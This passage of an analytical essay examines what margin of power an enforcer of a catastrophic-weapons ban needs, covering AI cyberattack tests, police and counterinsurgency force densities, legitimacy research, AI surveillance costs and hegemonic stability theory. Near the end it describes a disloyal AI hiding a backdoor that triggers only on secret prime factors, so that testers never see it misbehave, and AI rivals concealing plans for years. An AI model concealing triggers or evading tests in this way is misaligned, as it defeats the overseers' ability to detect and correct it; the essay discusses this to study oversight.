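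Controlling key inputs narrows the enforcer's search. If a pathogen can't be made without an ingredient that only a few companies sell, the enforcer can watch those companies and refuse suspicious orders. If this left 100 capable actors instead of 1,000, each could have a 0.01% chance of success, ten times the earlier limit, and the total risk would still be 1%. The control fails if one supplier doesn't take part or if defectors learn to make the ingredient themselves.

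Hardening targets, for example by improving ventilation or stockpiling protective equipment, reduces the lead the enforcer needs in everything else. In the 1,000-actor example, about one attack a year succeeds on average, so the enforcer has to stop 99% of attacks to reach a yearly risk of 1%. If hardening made nine in ten attacks fail, the enforcer would have to stop only 90% of them. Hardening also works against undetected attackers. Better ventilation in hospitals and stations can't be used against the public, so it lowers the minimum sufficient margin without bringing the enforcer closer to the maximum safe margin.

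### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

The best evidence comes from computer security. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newer models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had reported the first success by any model on a smaller, weakly defended network just that April, in three of ten attempts.

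The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs but needed 42.6 hours and $429. The newer model thus cut the time by nearly two-thirds.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Most importantly for an enforcer, the network had no active defenders, so the tests can't show whether defenders with equally good AI would have caught the intruding AI within those 15 hours.

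Harder targets still resist attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports on tests of the model against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Hardening seems to delay attackers, although the scores on the lower levels suggest that the delay may be short.

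Weaker actors soon get abilities similar to the leaders'. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on computer attacks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. An enforcer whose AI discovered a new kind of attack might have only four to seven months to protect everyone against it.

Defenders have used AI on a large scale too. In early November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The makers of the widely used Linux operating system had repaired more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws. Three weeks later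 the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. They exploited no new weaknesses, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the owners of the affected machines act. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out, the prediction that more investment will eventually favour defence assumes that companies invest. If attackers improve and a company does nothing, the attackers gain an advantage.

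Even a diligent company may find AI harder to use than its attackers do. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an attack works, while a defender's AI often can't tell whether it has succeeded. A failed attack may do the attacker no harm, but a faulty repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve repairs. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) quotes his conclusion that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". An enforcer with authority to repair other people's machines could act faster, but its mistakes would also spread faster.

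For now, AI seems to give attackers an advantage over organisations that are slow to fix their systems. In the longer run it could help defenders more, if they find nearly all the flaws and fix them promptly. Nobody has shown that defenders can do this across a whole economy.

The evidence on biological security is much thinner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. One reason to expect this, given in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), is that even a very capable AI model for predicting proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one. A vaccine also has to be tested, manufactured and distributed, whereas a software company can send a patch to millions of machines within hours.

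If that is right, an enforcer can't rely on its better AI to produce a cure in time, and has to depend more on finding projects early and controlling what they need. For example, it could require developers to remove dangerous data before training open-weight models. In October 2026 AISI found that this worked well for models that handle proteins, but that further training by users might undo it. The enforcer can't recall such a model once it is public, so the restriction would have to hold for as long as anyone kept a copy.

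## Police and soldiers per head, and what consent changes

An enforcer that inspects laboratories and follows up tips is doing police work, which most countries do with very few people relative to their population. Researchers compare countries by force density, the number of police or troops per 1,000 inhabitants. The European Union averaged 3.4 police officers per 1,000 people from 2020 to 2022, according to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law. Eurostat's *Police, court and prison personnel statistics* (2025) puts the EU total for 2023 at 1.54 million officers, the highest since at least 2012. The Czech Statistical Office's *Personnel in the criminal justice system* shows how much countries differ, with 1.4 officers per 1,000 people in Finland in 2021 and 5.1 in Croatia.

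The United States has fewer police per head than the EU. The FBI's *Officers Killed and Assaulted in the Line of Duty, 2024 Special Report* counts 737,035 full-time officers, and the population figures in the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation 2025* (2026) imply about 342 million inhabitants. That is roughly 2.2 officers per 1,000 people, or slightly more, since some agencies don't report. According to the India Justice Report, India had 1.5 officers per 1,000 people in January 2022, 22% below the number its governments had approved.

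Even these figures overstate how many police are on the streets. Keeping one officer on duty around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours a week, so the American force can have at most about one officer on duty for every 1,900 people.

Countries with more police per head don't necessarily have less crime. GroundUp's *How the size of South Africa’s police force compares to other countries* (2025) notes that Canada and Japan have fewer police per head than South Africa and far less violent crime. Something other than police numbers must keep most Canadians and Japanese from violence.

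### Where the figure of 20 per 1,000 comes from

Armies that occupy a country or fight an insurgency usually need many more people. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, argued that the number needed depends on the size of the population. Soldiers have to protect the inhabitants and cut off any support they give to the insurgents, which takes about as many soldiers whether there are a thousand insurgents or five thousand. The table compares Quinlivan's examples with ordinary policing.

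| Place | Police and troops per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| India, 2022 | 1.5 |
| United States, 2024 | 2.2 |
| American zone of Germany, after 1945 | 2.2 |
| Cambodia, UN mission of the early 1990s | 2.2 |
| European Union, 2020–2022 | 3.4 |
| Punjab, India, early 1990s | 5.7 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | 20 |
| Northern Ireland, for more than 25 years | 20 |

The same density had very different results in Germany and Cambodia. In Germany, one American constable for every 450 civilians was enough to keep public order and control the black market. In Cambodia, the UN force had no presence outside the large towns and couldn't have coerced the armed factions or protected people from them. Germany had surrendered completely and nobody was fighting the occupiers, while the Cambodian factions still had their weapons.

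The figures also depend on who counts as part of the force. Malaya's 20 per 1,000 covers soldiers, regular police and full-time special constables. Adding the part-time Home Guard, many of whom were unarmed or inactive, would raise it to 58.

Quinlivan's article doesn't set 20 per 1,000 as the minimum for defeating an insurgency, though many officials and journalists came to treat it that way, especially after the US Army and Marine Corps put the figure in their field manual in 2006. The article describes six military operations, and Quinlivan wrote that the link between force and population was "illustrated rather than proven" by them. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* counts 13 cases behind Quinlivan's conclusions, which is still very few. Some of the operations in the article weren't clear successes, and the campaign in Punjab involved hundreds of disappearances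 and summary executions.

Keeping 20 soldiers per 1,000 people in place takes a much larger army, because soldiers have to rest and retrain. If a third of the army is deployed on six-month tours, each soldier gets a year between tours, and the army needs 60 soldiers for every 20 in the field. Quinlivan calculated that holding a city of one million at 10 soldiers per 1,000 people could take a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions. An AI enforcer's machines would need repairs but not a year between tours, so it could keep a larger share of its force in use.

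### What larger samples of wars found

Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues tested the rule in *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (2010), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government. They compared peak force density with outcome in 41 large counterinsurgency campaigns since the Second World War. Using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of success, they estimated a 50% chance at 16 troops per 1,000 people and 75% at 40.

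Those two points determine the rest of the curve. At 20 per 1,000, the chance of success is about 55%. A 90% chance takes 64 per 1,000, and a 99% chance takes 116, more than the peak density of any campaign in the sample. The curve still gives a 32% chance of success with no troops, which suggests it is unreliable at the extremes.

The result also depends on three decisions about the data. Kneece and colleagues divided the troops by the population of the area where they were fighting, while most other researchers used the whole country's. They counted a campaign as a success if the government's side avoided military defeat, even if the insurgents later won politically. And they scored several campaigns as indecisive that others had scored as defeats. They report that changing any one of these decisions makes the link between density and success statistically insignificant. Density also did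 not predict outright victories. Some of their counts are inconsistent. Among campaigns above 20 per 1,000, they list four defeats in one passage and seven failures in another.

Other researchers have found weaker links or none. The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, found no correlation between force density and outcome in 83 conflicts. A US Army study of 42 insurgencies put the minimum at 2.8 soldiers per 1,000 people, about a seventh of the supposed rule, with more needed as violence rose.

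The largest study, published by Friedman in 2011, covered 171 campaigns since the First World War. According to the Dupuy Institute, Friedman found that campaigns with more troops per inhabitant in the contested area succeeded more often, but found no support for a threshold at 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants. In a model based on the data, raising the density sixteenfold, from 5 to 80 per 1,000, increased the chance of success by less than 15 percentage points.

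Comparing troops with insurgents instead of inhabitants doesn't give a reliable threshold either. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory found that governments with ten times as many troops as the insurgents had a 47% chance of success, and those with a hundred times as many had a 77% chance. These figures correspond to a decisiveness of about 0.6 in the ratio form of the contest function, close to Hwang's estimate for seventeenth-century battles. Researchers also distrust the data because nobody has a reliable count of a secret movement's members.

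Like the battle records, these studies may understate what troops achieve, because governments send more soldiers to the wars they find hardest. Researchers can't easily separate the effect of the troops from the difficulty of the war without campaigns in which troop numbers changed for reasons unrelated to that difficulty.

### What police numbers do to crime

Economists have had more success with the same problem in policing. Marginal Revolution's *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (2017) explains that simple comparisons often show police having no effect on crime, or even show more crime where there are more police. Police do reduce crime, but these comparisons can miss the effect because cities hire more police in response to crime. Researchers therefore look for changes in police numbers that were unrelated to crime.

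Chalfin and McCrary (2013), in *The Effect of Police on Crime*, thought that bad records were an even bigger obstacle. Counting errors in a city's police figures can make real changes in the force seem to have little effect. After correcting for these errors in data on American cities from 1960 to 2010, they estimated that 10% more police reduces the total cost of crime by about 5%, with a larger effect on violent crime than on property crime. Chalfin and McCrary (2018), in *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?*, found that their corrected estimates were similar to those from studies of changes in police numbers that were unrelated to crime.

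Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, estimated that each additional officer prevents about 0.1 homicides a year. They used 38 years of data on 242 large American cities, according to the Niskanen Center's *When cities add cops, Black residents could have the most to gain*. The reduction in homicides per head was twice as large for Black victims as for white ones, though according to an earlier version of the paper, cities with large Black populations benefited less from hiring. Larger forces made fewer arrests for serious crimes and more for minor offences such as drug possession, and the extra minor arrests fell disproportionately on Black people. An enforcer with more inspectors than it needs for serious breaches might similarly have them pursue trivial ones, and lose support as a result.

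Extra police evidently reduce crime, but with strongly diminishing returns. If the relation that Chalfin and McCrary found held for changes of any size, halving crime would take four times as many police. Cutting it by 90% would take a hundred times as many, which in the United States would mean more than a fifth of the population. Nobody has tested increases that large, and the estimates come from much smaller ones. But they are no evidence that an enforcer could reach the 99% success needed against engineered pathogens just by hiring more inspectors.

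### When the police disappear

The opposite extreme has occurred a few times. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested much of the Danish police force and deported about 2,000 officers to concentration camps. Unarmed watchmen took over in Copenhagen and could do little unless they caught an offender in the act. The Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenaes reported that the city had ten robberies in all of 1939, about ten a month in 1943, and more than a hundred a month after the arrests. Thefts reported to insurance companies rose at least tenfold, even though the courts punished convicted thieves much more severely.

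Fraud and embezzlement hardly increased. Once someone discovers those crimes, the culprit is usually obvious, so offenders had less reason to think the loss of the police would protect them. This fits the evidence that the certainty of being caught deters people more than how severe the punishment is.

About 3,700 Montreal police officers went on strike for some 16 hours on 7 October 1969. Crowds looted shops, and a provincial police officer was shot dead. According to figures cited by the criminologist Lawrence Sherman, bank robberies rose to about fifty times their normal hourly rate and commercial burglaries to about fourteen times.

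Both cases probably exaggerate the effect of removing police from a peaceful city. Denmark was occupied and short of goods, and crime had been rising for years. In Montreal, the fiftyfold increase in bank robberies came from only a handful in one day, and much of the violence began when taxi drivers attacked the garage of a limousine company they had been fighting for months. Erdwin Pfuhl, a sociologist who studied police strikes in eleven American cities in the 1970s, found no consistent rise in reported crime. However, people may not report crimes when they think no one will come, which could hide a rise.

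Copenhagen also had well over half a million inhabitants. Even with almost no police and a hundred robberies a month, nearly all residents still did not rob anyone.

### Why people comply without being forced

To find out why people obey the law, the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984 and about half of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who thought the police and courts had a right to be obeyed, which Tyler called legitimacy, reported breaking fewer laws. This belief predicted compliance better than people's estimates of their chance of being caught. Legitimacy depended largely on whether people thought the authorities used fair procedures, and less on whether they had won their own cases.

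Margaret Levi, a political scientist who studied how rulers collect taxes, gave threats a larger role. She called paying taxes "quasi-voluntary compliance" because most people choose to pay, but the state punishes those it catches not paying. People choose to pay if they believe that the ruler will keep its side of the bargain and that others will pay too. Punishing a few cheats therefore deters others from cheating and also assures everyone else that they aren't being taken advantage of.

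Levi's account fits arms agreements well, since a state may be glad to give up a weapon as long as its rivals do. An enforcer could keep such a state to a ban without threatening it, by proving that its rivals were complying. The enforcer would need good inspections and a reputation for honest reports, but hardly any strength relative to the state.

Willing people also supply information. Police learn of most crimes because someone calls them, and an officer who already has a name and address can do in an hour what might otherwise take weeks. Staff or suppliers who are willing to talk can expose a secret weapons project in the same way. Suppose each person who knows about a project has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. A project with 30 staff then has a 96% chance of exposure, and one with five staff has a 41% chance. If the chance of reporting is only 2% per person, the 30-person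 project has a 45% chance of exposure. AI could weaken this protection by reducing the number of people a project needs, since someone who works alone with AI systems has no colleagues to report them.

The sociologist Matthew Desmond and colleagues found signs that mistrust of the police reduces this information. They estimated that Milwaukee residents made about 22,000 fewer emergency calls in the year after the press reported that police officers had beaten a Black man, Frank Jude. Michael Zoorob reanalysed the data and argued that the result depended on an unusual period. Desmond and colleagues disputed this.

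### Does legitimacy cause compliance?

Tyler's interviews can't settle whether legitimacy makes people comply. Law-abiding people may think better of the police because they seldom get into trouble with them, and people may overstate both their respect for the law and their obedience to it. Several researchers have therefore run experiments.

In Queensland, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues asked police at randomly chosen roadside breath tests to explain the purpose of the test, invite questions and thank the driver. Drivers who met these officers later expressed more trust in the police and more willingness to comply, but only about one in eight returned the questionnaire. When Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford ran a similar trial in Scotland, drivers who were supposed to get this treatment trusted the police no more than other drivers did and were less satisfied.

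In a trial in three American cities, David Weisburd and colleagues gave some officers 40 hours of training in fair treatment and sent them to randomly chosen high-crime places, while officers without the training went to others. The trained officers made over 60% fewer arrests, and reported crime was 14% lower where they worked. Yet residents there didn't regard the police as more legitimate. Fair treatment may have reduced crime in some other way, or the surveys may have missed a change in attitude among the few people who commit most of the crime.

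The criminologist Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed this research in 2017 and concluded that it showed a link between fair treatment, legitimacy and compliance, but hadn't established that fair treatment and legitimacy cause compliance. The three-city trial somewhat strengthens the case for fair treatment, but not the case that it works through legitimacy.

Popular support also seems to affect how much force a government needs against an insurgency. Where an insurgency had a narrow political base, the Dupuy Institute found that the ratio of troops to insurgents made little difference to the outcome. Against broadly popular insurgencies, governments lost every time with a ratio of 5 to 1 or less, lost half the time with between 6 and 10 to 1, and won three-quarters of the time with 10 to 1 or more. Kneece and colleagues found that forces drawn mainly from developed countries did worse than others,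 and took this to mean that local troops have an advantage over Western ones. These findings are also correlations, and a historian may judge an insurgency to have been popular partly because it won.

Willing compliance seems to greatly reduce the force an enforcer needs, but it is less clear that anyone knows how to produce it. Designers can't assume that polite inspectors will make a hostile state willing to comply.

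### How the share of willing compliers changes the force

Suppose that one officer can keep ten unwilling people in check, and that willing people need no policing. The force density is then a tenth of the number of unwilling people per 1,000. Suppose also that searching for offenders takes three-quarters of an officer's work, and that tips from the public reduce this part in proportion to the share of willing people. If 80% of people are willing, tips remove 80% of the searching, which is 60% of the total work.

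| Share who comply willingly | Officers per 1,000 without tips | Officers per 1,000 with tips |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 20 | 8 |
| 50% | 50 | 31 |
| 0% | 100 | 100 |

If one officer can control ten unwilling people, a fall in willing compliance from 98% to 80% raises the force needed from 2 to 20 per 1,000. The force must grow tenfold because the unwilling minority has, even though a large majority is willing in both cases. If the police also rely on tips from the public, the force has to grow fifteenfold, because there are more offenders to control and fewer people helping to find them. The numbers are invented, though the two force levels happen to match the densities of ordinary policing and of Malaya. The example illustrates how two places with similar populations can need very different forces.

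Levi's conditional compliers make the required force less predictable. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 700 always comply, 20 never comply willingly, and 280 comply as long as at least 90% of the others do. Two officers are enough while the 280 believe that enough others are complying. If a rumour of widespread cheating convinces them that compliance has fallen below 90%, they stop complying, which makes the rumour true. The force then needs 30 officers. An enforcer that had planned for normal times would have a fifteenth of the officers it needed and could not punish enough people to stop the cheating from spreading.

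Consent helps much less when a single defector can cause a catastrophe. In the earlier example, 1,000 actors could make a pathogen, and a 0.1% yearly chance of success for each gave a 63% chance that at least one would succeed. If 980 of them became unwilling to try, the risk would fall to 2%. But most of those 980 would probably never have tried. If the danger came entirely from the other 20, each with about a 5% chance of success, the risk would be 64% whether or not the 980 consented, and their consent would help only through the tips and access they provided.

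### One loyal AI for every person

If an enforcer could expect no willing compliance at all, the most extreme response would be to watch everyone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) considers an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance and can make any number of AI systems reliably loyal to its goals. These systems are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means they can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The institution could assign each person their own AI system to watch them constantly.

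That would be a density of 1,000 per 1,000 inhabitants, fifty times the rule for counterinsurgency. Matching it around the clock with people working 40 hours a week would require more than four guards per inhabitant. Finnveden and colleagues think this is much more than stability would require, and offer it only to show that control is possible in principle.

They based the price on the cost of renting eight Nvidia A100 chips in 2022, about $10 an hour. Together, those chips perform between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, probably at least as many as a human brain. At that price, a watcher costs $87,600 a year. One for each of 8.2 billion people would cost about $720 trillion a year, roughly six times the world's annual output.

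Newer chips have made this cheaper but still unaffordable. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the low end of that range, and rented for roughly $2 to $4 an hour in 2025. A watcher that needed just one H100 would cost $17,500 to $35,000 a year, so watching everyone would cost more than the world's whole output. There are also far too few chips. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply that the world had the equivalent of 12 to 17 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the enforcer would need 500 to 700 times as many.

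The cost could fall quickly. *AGI and Lock-in* reports that the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After ten years at the slow end of that range, the cheaper watcher would cost about $2,900 a year, and watching everyone would take about a fifth of the world's current output. After ten years at the fast end, it would cost about $60 a year, or half a trillion dollars for everyone, which a rich institution could easily afford. Present chip designs are approaching physical limits, but Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to speed up progress and make the world much richer.

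Nobody knows whether a watcher needs as much computing power as a brain. Most people spend most of the day doing nothing that could threaten anyone, and a much smaller program could detect when that changed. If everyone had a monitor using a thousandth of an H100, and one person in 10,000 also had a full watcher, the whole system would need about 9 million H100s, fewer than existed at the end of 2025. That total excludes the cameras and microphones, and whatever the system would need to make people accept them.

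An enforcer with a narrow task, such as enforcing a pathogen ban, needs far less computing power still. It could assign a hundred H100s to each of 1,000 laboratories and use less than 1% of the world's AI compute, so computing power is unlikely to limit enforcement. The enforcer would have more trouble finding unlisted laboratories and getting sensors into the listed ones.

### How much less control might be enough

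Finnveden and colleagues say they are less sure how little control a dominant institution would need. They think it might only have to reliably stop others from gaining extremely destructive capabilities and from leaving for regions of space it didn't control, where they could build up a rival power. Anyone trying to match its armed forces would need so much industry that the institution would probably notice without much surveillance, and destroying the institution would require destroying copies of everything important all over the world.

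An institution that relies on loyal AI systems for its essential work would probably not need to censor ideas. Human dictatorships censor because they depend on soldiers and officials who might change their minds, but this institution wouldn't need the population's support. The population could still have a say through elections, if the institution's goals allowed for them. Censorship might become necessary if some arguments could make the AI systems disloyal, which Finnveden and colleagues consider unlikely.

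They mention two threats that could require more control. One is an easily made weapon of mass destruction, which might call for the extensive surveillance Bostrom described. The other is hacking, their main uncertainty, because an attack on a highly centralised system might cause worldwide damage that would not occur in a more divided world.

We can't derive the smallest sufficient margin from this account, because it starts with an institution that is already far stronger than everyone else. It does suggest that such an institution could leave most of life alone. An enforcer without that lead would have to guard against rival armies as well as hidden laboratories, and would depend more on the population's help.

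### Watching AI systems that are more capable

Once AI systems can defect on their own, officers need to be counted per 1,000 actors, including both people and AI systems. If there were ten independent AI systems for every person, 20 officers per 1,000 actors would mean 220 per 1,000 people. AI systems trained to respect the ban could also comply willingly and report other systems that broke it. But their willingness may be less stable than a human population's. If half of all systems were copies of one model with a hidden fault, they might all stop complying on the same day.

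A watcher also has to understand what it sees. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a loyal AI might not grasp the purpose or consequences of a much more capable AI's actions. A guard who knows no chemistry learns little from watching a chemist all day, and adding nine more such guards doesn't help.

Finnveden and colleagues hope that the institution could check on a more capable system by making each new system only slightly better than the last and having several of the older ones, with more computing power, examine each of its decisions. They also discuss putting a system in simulated crises to see whether it stays loyal, but testers can't simulate everything. For example, a disloyal system could behave well until someone showed it the two large prime factors of a particular number. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but working out which two were multiplied can be practically impossible.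 The testers couldn't produce those factors, so they would never see the system misbehave.

Tools that read a system's internal computations might expose such a plan before the system acted on it. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to make large sacrifices could eventually build AGI that is transparent enough, but they acknowledge significant uncertainty. The enforcer would also need access to the internal computations of a system that belonged to someone else, and a defector would be unlikely to grant it.

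If none of this works, the institution may have to stay at the cutting edge of AI, possibly by banning every AI better than its own. The enforcer of a pathogen ban would then have to enforce a second ban that is much harder to accept, because many companies want to make a better AI and hardly any want to make a plague. If 98% of those it polices accepted the first ban and only 80% accepted the second, the enforcer would need ten times the force by the simple calculation above, and it would have to use that force against the most capable actors in the world.

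## What the record of dominant states shows

The closest historical counterpart to an enforcer is a hegemon, a state much stronger than the rest that sets and upholds rules among them. Scholars have focused on nineteenth-century Britain and the United States since 1945. Both tried to make other countries follow rules, though neither existed to uphold a single ban, and both had a large enough lead to show what strength can achieve.

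### Order as a service and order by force

Hegemonic stability theory holds that the world economy works best when one state dominates it. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger proposed this in 1973 to explain why the Depression of the 1930s was so deep and long. He argued that some country had to keep its markets open to other countries' unsold goods, lend abroad when private lenders stopped, and supply cash in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but could no longer afford to, and the United States, which had the money, was unwilling.

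Stability of this kind is a public good. It benefits even the countries that pay nothing towards it, so most would rather leave the cost to others. In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane (1982) explained that states that are large relative to the group have more reason to provide such goods themselves. Suppose that upholding a ban costs 30 a year and is worth 100 a year to all states together. A state would pay the full 30 alone if it got 40% of the benefit, but not if it got 10%. In this version of the theory, the leader must therefore get more than 30% of the benefit, but the theory doesn't specify how much stronger than a rule-breaker the leader must be.

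The political scientist Robert Gilpin saw more coercion in such orders. In his account, the dominant state writes rules that suit it, makes the others obey and has them share the cost. States grow at different rates, so the rules gradually stop matching the distribution of power, and in the past a great war has usually decided who wrote the next ones.

The two versions predict different amounts of resistance. In Kindleberger's, small states receive a service for less than it costs, so they have little reason to rebel. In Gilpin's, they obey because they are forced to, so the hegemon must be strong enough to coerce them as well as provide the service. An enforcer of a pathogen ban would probably start closer to Kindleberger's version, since nearly every state is safer without plagues. It would move towards Gilpin's if whoever controlled it began to demand payment or favourable rules. John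 Conybeare, a critic of the theory, argued that dominant states may have the most to gain from exploiting weaker ones. Joanne Gowa replied that they could hold back to protect their long-run reputation. But reputation restrains only a state that will need the others' cooperation later, and an enforcer with overwhelming power might not need it.

The historical evidence for hegemonic stability theory is thin. The theory generalised from two periods of fairly open trade, and Keohane noted that new research was casting doubt on whether Britain had been a hegemon in any meaningful sense. Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, recounts that American scholars took up the theory when their own country's dominance seemed to be fading, and so they saw hegemonic decline as the change that most needed explaining.

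### Doing without a hegemon

Duncan Snidal pointed out in 1985 that the theory rules out collective action by assumption. Suppose the numerical example had no large state, only ten equal ones that each get 10% of the benefit. If four of them split the cost, each pays 7.5 and gains 10. If one left, the other three would each pay 10 for a benefit of 10, so they would have no reason to continue. Each of the four would therefore lose by leaving, so the arrangement can hold even though the other six pay nothing. Snidal concluded that a hegemon's decline could even improve matters, because middle-sized states that had been free riding might start to contribute, and the benefits might be shared more evenly.

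A fifth contributor would reduce each member's payment to 6, but it would also make the group less stable in one respect, because any member could then leave and expect the other four to continue. Small groups also have to agree on who belongs, which a hegemon doesn't. Still, Snidal's argument means that a few states could pay for an enforcer and supply its forces without any of them dominating the rest.

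Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) argues instead that cooperation can continue after a hegemon declines, because states that expect to deal with each other for years can answer cheating with cheating. Institutions help by reporting who has cheated and by saving governments from negotiating every agreement from scratch. They are also easier to maintain than to create, so a hegemon may be needed to found an institution that can later continue without one.

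Keohane's argument is stronger for trade than for weapons. A government that discovers an illegal tariff can respond with its own the next month, with little lost on either side, but one that discovers a rival's finished pathogen may have no chance to respond. The argument supports a lasting inspectorate whose reports every state relies on, but it gives less reason to think that the force behind the inspectors could safely decline.

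### Whether a large lead prevents war

The traditional theory of the balance of power holds that peace is safest when rivals are about equal, because neither side can count on winning. In 1958 the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued the reverse. In his power transition theory, a dominant state far ahead of the rest has no need to fight, and its rivals have no hope of winning. War becomes a danger when a rising state that dislikes the existing order catches up with the leader.

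Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in 1980 on pairs of leading powers since 1860. They found no major war in ten periods when one side was clearly stronger or the two stayed level, and five wars in ten periods when one overtook the other. Researchers in this tradition usually treat two states as equal once the weaker has 80% of the stronger's power. Taken literally, that threshold means a dominant state could avoid a war over leadership by having just over 1.25 times the power of its strongest rival.

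That figure can't serve as an enforcer's minimum sufficient margin. The 80% line is a convention for sorting cases, and five wars are too few to show that anything changes there. It isn't obvious why equality should matter. If both governments can see power shifting, the declining one can make concessions along the way, which should work as well when its rival has 70% of its power as when it has 100% or 130%. The theory is also about wars over who leads, but a state with a tenth of the leader's power may still build a banned weapon even though it has no hope of replacing the leader.

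*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports that there is still no consensus on whether equality or preponderance is more likely to set off military disputes. It attributes part of the confusion to researchers forgetting that a state's strength declines with distance. In *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, Moul (2003) criticized tests of this question for mixing nuclear standoffs with conventional rivalries and overlooking geography and alliances.

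*Gravitating toward War* (Hegre 2008) argues that one state's much greater power may keep a pair of states at peace, but that larger and more powerful countries have more ability and more incentive to fight. States with strengths of 100 and 10 have the same ratio as states with strengths of 10 and 1, yet Hegre's argument suggests more conflict between the first two. An enforcer that widened its lead by growing might therefore end up in more fights than one that kept the same ratio by limiting everyone's arms, including its own.

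The choice of index can matter more than any of this. Many studies use the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a country's shares of the world's population, city-dwellers, energy use, iron and steel output, soldiers and military spending. The political scientist Michael Beckley objected that such totals ignore what a country must spend on feeding, policing and defending its own people. He proposed estimating net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per head, and found that this identified the winners of past wars and disputes more reliably than the usual totals. For example, Britain easily won the First Opium War, which it began in 1839, even though China had the larger economy.

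The table applies these measures to China and the United States. The GDP figures are for 2024 and the CINC scores for 2012.

| Measure | China's power as a share of American power | Position on the 80% rule |
|---|---|---|
| CINC | over 150% | China has overtaken |
| GDP, adjusted for prices | about 130% | China has overtaken |
| GDP at market exchange rates | about 64% | not yet equal |
| GDP × GDP per head, adjusted for prices | about 41% | far from equal |
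| GDP × GDP per head, market rates | about 10% | very far from equal |

A reader could conclude from the table either that the dangerous transition is over or that it may never come. *Deficiency of Disparity*, a critique of power transition theory as a guide to policy, raises the same problem of contradictory measures. It adds that totals of national power leave out the political and military details that can decide a particular war. Beckley's correction is similar to counting only an enforcer's usable power.

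### Balancing and American primacy

If preponderance is useful to the leading state, other states have reason to prevent it. They can balance against the strongest state by building up arms or forming alliances. Many theorists expected Russia, China, Japan and Europe to balance against the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that a large enough lead makes balancing futile. No single state could catch up soon, and a coalition would have to include most of the other major powers, many of which distrust their neighbours more than they distrust a country across an ocean. A state that tried to become strong enough to challenge the United States would alarm its own region first. Wohlforth therefore expected American dominance to be durable and peaceful, and thought the main threat to it was that the United States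 would lose interest. The lead had been growing. Brooks and Wohlforth recount that through the 1990s Russia's decline accelerated and Japan stagnated while the American economy had one of its most vigorous expansions.

The prediction about balancing held up well for about fifteen years. Christopher Layne, who expected American dominance to end, conceded in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* that no new great power had yet emerged to restore the balance. According to *World Out of Balance* (2011), European defence spending had fallen since the Cold War, and states kept working with the United States after the invasion of Iraq when it suited them or when they had to.

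But Wohlforth's explanation isn't the only one. Other states may have held back because they didn't feel threatened, or because they were waiting. *World Out of Balance* mentions that China didn't want to provoke countermeasures before it was ready. Duan's *Power transition in process* argues that dominant states often fail to identify a challenger in time because a rising power may deliberately accommodate them while it is weak. Since the absence of balancing looks the same in all these cases, an enforcer that took it as proof that its rivals had given up could be badly wrong, especially if the rivals were AI systems able to conceal their plans for years.

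Scholars now disagree about whether balancing has begun. Brooks (2023) argues in *The Myth of Multipolarity* that it is still largely absent and that other countries cannot match American power by joining alliances. *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), a published exchange on that article, includes the reply that even weak balancing is informative and that the American technological lead might not decide a war with China.

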